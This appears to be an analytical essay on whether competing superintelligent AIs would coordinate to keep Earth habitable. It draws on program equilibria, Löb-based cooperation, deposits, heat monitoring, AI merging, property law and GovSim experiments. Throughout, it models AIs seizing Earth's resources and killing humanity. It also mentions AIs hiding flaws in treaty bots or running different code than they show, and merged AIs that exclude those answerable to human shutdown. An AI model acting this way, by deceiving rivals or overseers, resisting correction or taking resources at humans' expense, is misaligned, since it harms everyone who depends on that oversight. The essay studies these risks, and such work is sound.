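Competition has sometimes led to results that almost nobody would have chosen. Farming produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farmers tended to win fights over territory, although early farmers were more malnourished and more diseased. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls a future that comes about in this way evolutionary, and gives three conditions that could prevent it:

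- a world government that bans practices which give an advantage but which people don't want
- strong coordination among separate powers
- a defensive advantage so great that a group can ignore its competitors and still keep its territory

Assadi finds it hard to see how anyone could avoid an evolutionary future without at least one of these three conditions. If that is right, the chance of such a future is at least the chance that all three are missing. For example, if each condition had a 50 percent chance of arising when the ones before it had not, the chance of an evolutionary future would be at least 1 in 8. To bring this minimum below 1 percent, each condition's chance would have to be about 78 percent.

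A dominant AI would amount to a world government, whereas competing AIs would have to coordinate to keep the Earth habitable. A strong defence would let an AI keep people alive in shelters on its own territory, but it couldn't keep out the heat from its rivals' factories. Even if the AIs were able to coordinate, they could still choose an outcome that kills everyone.

AIs would also have to agree to keep Earth habitable within about the first nine doublings of energy use, before waste heat becomes dangerous. The contributor who made the selection argument would be moderately surprised if superintelligences never learned to coordinate well. But they might learn only after many generations, when competition had already changed what AIs want.

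The AIs have less reason to break the agreement as they grow. After about 44 doublings, they would use as much energy as the Sun gives off, and taking the sunlight that reaches Earth would add less than a billionth to their supply. An AI that cared only slightly about humans would then leave Earth its sunlight even without an agreement, unless it wanted the planet's matter. The agreement therefore matters most during the 35 doublings before that point, which would take about three years if the AIs' energy use doubled every month.

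### Monitoring and penalties

In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, avoided overfishing without an outside power enforcing their rules. They limited licences, divided the water into numbered spots, and drew lots for them. Each fisher then moved along one spot every day. Assadi cites them to show that coordination doesn't always need a government. But the fishers lived in one place, could watch each other, and expected to fish there again the next year.

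AIs could deter cheating by putting up deposits that they lose if they are caught. Jon Hovi and collaborators proposed this for environmental treaties, where countries would put large sums in escrow and lose them if they broke the rules. Assadi suggests that it could work for other agreements. In the two-AI game, if a cheat is caught with probability q, the deposit must be worth more than 1/(6q) of all resources. That is a third of what each AI expects to own if cheats are always caught, and two-thirds if half are caught. If fewer than one in three are caught, no deposit is large enough. With only two AIs, there is also no third party to hold the deposits.

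Rivals could monitor each other by measuring heat, because any industry large enough to overheat Earth has to radiate its heat into space. But if they relied on detection alone, they would have to react extremely fast. If growth is 13 percent slower in space than on Earth and the rival notices cheating after one doubling, the cheat has 52 percent of all resources. If there were no penalty for cheating and resources doubled monthly, the rival would have to notice within about an eighth of a second to keep the cheat from gaining more than a billionth of all resources.

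*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that cooperation can become stable when players meet repeatedly or link one game to others, which gives them another way to punish cheats. The decision about Earth can't be repeated once people have died, but AIs could link it to a wider peace. Suppose that breaking the agreement over Earth started an arms race that used up half of everyone's resources. An AI that cheated would win two-thirds of the resources but keep only a third, less than the half it would have had by holding back. AIs would then have a selfish reason to spare humans.

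The threat might not be believable, though, because both AIs would be better off making a new peace after the cheating. Assadi describes a similar problem between countries. If both agree that one has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, they could divide what they disagree over 60 to 40 instead of fighting. But that division would make the stronger country even stronger, and nothing would stop it from demanding more.

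The AIs might build "treaty bots", robots that enforce an agreement independently of their makers, but one party could hide a flaw in the design. Entrants in the Underhanded C Contest write harmful code that looks innocent, and the 2015 task was about nuclear disarmament. The winning program looked like a legitimate warhead detector, but it changed how much data the detector analysed so that an object with very little nuclear material would count as a weapon. A country could have used it to get credit for dismantling fake warheads.

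#### AIs that arrive later

An agreement binds only the AIs that made it. Suppose they have limited their industry on Earth to a safe level and moved further growth into space, where it doubles every 34 days. A new AI outside the agreement then starts on Earth with a millionth of their industry there and doubles it every 30 days. Its industry would match theirs on Earth after 20 months and could double the waste heat.

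By then, the other AIs would be nearly 200,000 times its size and could easily stop it. But they might not if the agreement doesn't require them to, or if each waits for another to act. They would also have to prevent one another from secretly creating such a newcomer to use Earth on their behalf.

### Programs that read each other

AIs might make cheating pointless by reading each other's code before they act. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, analysed games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's. A version of his simplest program for the game over Earth would have two instructions:

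1. If the other program is identical to this one, hold back.
2. Otherwise, use Earth.

If both AIs submit this program, both hold back. If one submits a different program, the other uses Earth, so the AI that switched gets at most half of all resources. Had it submitted this program, it would have gotten the same half and humans would have survived. Cheating no longer gains an AI the sixth of all resources that made it attractive, so even slight concern for humans is enough reason to hold back.

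Tennenholtz calls such a pair of programs a program equilibrium, because neither player can do better by changing its program alone. He proves that programs can support any achievable outcome that gives every player at least what it could get if the others did their best to punish it. In this game, an AI can always get half by using Earth. Both AIs using Earth is therefore an equilibrium too, so reading each other's code makes an agreement possible but doesn't guarantee one. An AI would also refuse any bargain that left it more than a billionth short of half, so the terms have to be nearly equal.

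#### Proofs of cooperation

Tennenholtz's program cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that adding a harmless comment to one copy would make the other refuse to cooperate. He studied a more flexible program that looks for a mathematical proof, up to a certain length, that the other program will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one.

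Two of these programs seem likely to wait for each other forever, but they cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. Let X be the statement that both programs cooperate.
2. If a short enough proof of X exists, both programs find it and cooperate, so X is true.
3. Each program can prove step 2 by reading the code.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, says that if a system can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", it can prove X. Critch proves a version for proofs of limited length.
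5. The programs therefore find a proof of X, and both cooperate.

The same logic can also lead programs to defect. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) examines a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Two copies with enough time to search will find a proof of mutual defection and defect, even though the rule sounds more generous. The outcomes are hard to guess. When the researchers described two of the stricter programs to about 100 computer science students and faculty, about 95 percent wrongly predicted that the programs would defect.

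They also studied programs that act partly at random. If each program cooperates with a probability q of at least one half, both cooperate at least 2q − 1 of the time. When q is 99.9 percent, both cooperate at least 99.8 percent of the time. That is very reliable by human standards, but each AI still faces a 0.1 percent chance that its rival defects. This is about 170,000 times the highest chance that an AI with slight concern for humans could accept in the game over Earth.

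A program can also run the other program and observe what it does, an approach Critch and colleagues credit to Oesterheld. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, describes such programs as relatively robust, partly because they treat any two programs the same if those programs act the same way.

All of this requires AIs to understand each other's code. Critch and colleagues point out that their stricter program won't reward an opponent whose code is too tangled to analyse, even if that opponent would have cooperated. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi argues that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and more like brains than formally verifiable software. AIs might redesign themselves to be easier to read, but they would have to finish before Earth became uninhabitable. An AI could also show its rivals one program and run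 another.

### Merging into one AI

In *trade or merge?*, an email to a discussion list, Dai (2008) suggested that AIs could build a new AI together instead of checking each other's code. The new AI would pursue a weighted average of their aims, and they would give it everything they owned. They would need to verify it only once, while building it. Dai thought this much easier than proving what code an existing AI was running, and concluded that any society of AIs might merge into one.

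The merged AI would be a dominant AI. If it gave equal weight to the aims of ten equal AIs, it might spare humans even if only one of the ten cared about them. Suppose the AI that cares values human survival at a billionth of all resources. A month's delay takes 1 in 600 billion of all resources from each of the ten, so that AI could compensate the other nine and still gain. However, an AI that slightly wanted humans dead could outbid it just as easily.

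To merge, the AIs must also be able to write down and combine their aims. If they can't, they have to train a successor to pursue a compromise, and that training may go wrong as their own did. Dai noted that minds that merge by modifying themselves may also need a trusted third party to check the changes, and the last two groups would have no third party left.

*Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* concludes that an AI that lets humans shut it down or change it probably couldn't merge with one that doesn't. The AIs most answerable to humans might therefore have no say in the merged AI's aims. Humans would also find it hard to take part, because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them.

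### Rules that protect whoever already holds territory

People might survive even if no AI cared about them, as long as AIs kept general rules against taking what others own. In *Prefer Law To Values*, Hanson compares humans among far more capable robots to retirees choosing a country to live in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly need a country that respects their property. He thinks people could live comfortably for a long time if robots applied the same law to humans as to each other.

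Assadi argues that AIs would have a selfish reason to keep such a law, because if they took everything humans owned, each would have to wonder whether it was next. He points out that the rest of the United States could take Alaska's roughly $1 trillion of wealth, but doing so would destroy everyone's trust that their own property was safe. *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* makes a similar argument and adds that a group with many ties to the rest of society would hear early of a plan against it and could suggest other victims.

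This argument looks strong in the two-AI game. If both AIs take Earth, each still ends up with half of all resources and gains only its share of a month's growth, or 1 in 120 billion of the total. It would lose more than that if taking Earth raised the chance of another AI later taking its half by more than 1 in 60 billion. But when the numbers are this small, a slight reason not to spare humans matters as much. AIs might expect endless disputes over which of them could speak for humans and use their planet.

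*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, denies that taking human property would set a worrying precedent. Nobody thinks a farmer is a thief for taking a hen's eggs, and AIs might likewise respect each other's property without respecting ours. They might also be able to inspect each other's minds, in which case they wouldn't need to judge an AI's honesty by how it treated humans.

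The page also describes an imaginary city whose laws give mice most of the property and let them make all the big decisions, and predicts that humans would soon be in charge. This is a good reason to doubt that humans could keep most of the economy. It is weaker evidence that humans would lose everything, since the people in the example could run the city and still leave the mice a field.

Both sides accept that a rule can change. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* observes that law protects the weak as long as a majority, weighted by power, stays committed to enforcing it. Assadi considers three rules that AIs might switch to: property rights only for a single superintelligence, only for those with superhuman skill at coordinating, or only for AIs. He thinks a switch is less likely if many different AIs develop gradually and work in organisations alongside humans. Amazon already respects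 the property of someone selling ice cream on a beach, even though it is far better at coordinating.

Assadi's most troubling example is Tasmania. Its people had been isolated for about 12,000 years and had lost much of their technology, and Europeans found no authorities to negotiate with. They slaughtered many Tasmanians in a brief war and moved the survivors to a penal colony, where they gradually died out. Assadi guesses that a powerful society of AIs is most likely to take everything from humans if it also appears suddenly and has few ties to them.

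His argument is therefore strongest if AIs become powerful within the existing legal system. A takeover would break that system before the AIs had to decide what to do with Earth, and the AIs would already have shown one another that they were willing to take human property. They might still agree on new rules for themselves, but they would have no particular reason to restore humans' old rights.

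Property rights might not be enough to keep people alive. In Critch's story, three automated organisations divide Earth peacefully, but everyone dies. To keep people alive, a rule protecting human land would also have to limit the heat its neighbours produce.

### Experiments with agents that share a resource

*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation that tests how language models manage shared resources they can use up. In its three scenarios, agents fish in the same lake, graze sheep on the same pasture, or run factories that pollute. In the lake scenario, each agent decides how many tons of fish to catch every month. If the agents catch too many, the fish die out, and if they catch too few, they miss out on food.

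For example, if a lake holds at most 100 tons of fish and the remaining fish double every month, five agents can each catch 10 tons a month indefinitely, because the 50 tons left grow back to 100. If each takes 15 tons, only 25 are left, and the lake recovers to just 50.

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) repeated the setup with five agents that all used the same model and chose their catches privately. It considers whether agents fail to cooperate because they can't foresee the long-term effects of their choices, so a special prompt told each agent that the stock would shrink the next month if everyone caught more than a stated amount. AIs sharing Earth would need a similar figure for waste heat, but a capable AI could calculate it.

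*Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studied how relationships between AI agents affect cooperation in groups of three or five. It tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1, Qwen-3-32B and LLaMA-3.3-70B, and all agents in a group ran on the same model. The agents alternated between fishing and open discussion for up to 12 months, and the researchers ran each condition five times. They measured how long the fish lasted, how much the agents caught, how equally they shared the catch, and how often they took too much.

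Using one model for the whole group lets the researchers study relationships without differences in ability affecting the results. But competing AIs might differ greatly in ability, and a stronger one might expect to gain more by breaking an agreement than by keeping it.

A more basic difference is that even a completely selfish agent in GovSim has a reason to protect the fish, because it wants to catch more later. In the two-AI game, an AI that uses Earth loses nothing it wants except human survival. Agents could therefore succeed in GovSim through foresight, without any concern for others. In a closer test, agents would share a lake whose fish were useless to them in the long run but kept a village alive, and each agent would gain an advantage over its rivals by draining the lake.

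There are also far too few runs to show the reliability needed if AIs care only slightly about humans. If all five runs in a condition succeeded, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45 percent, at 95 percent confidence. To show that an agreement fails less than 6 times in a billion, researchers would need about 500 million runs with no failures. Even then, the result would apply only to the models and conditions tested, and more capable AIs might find ways to cheat that those models never tried.
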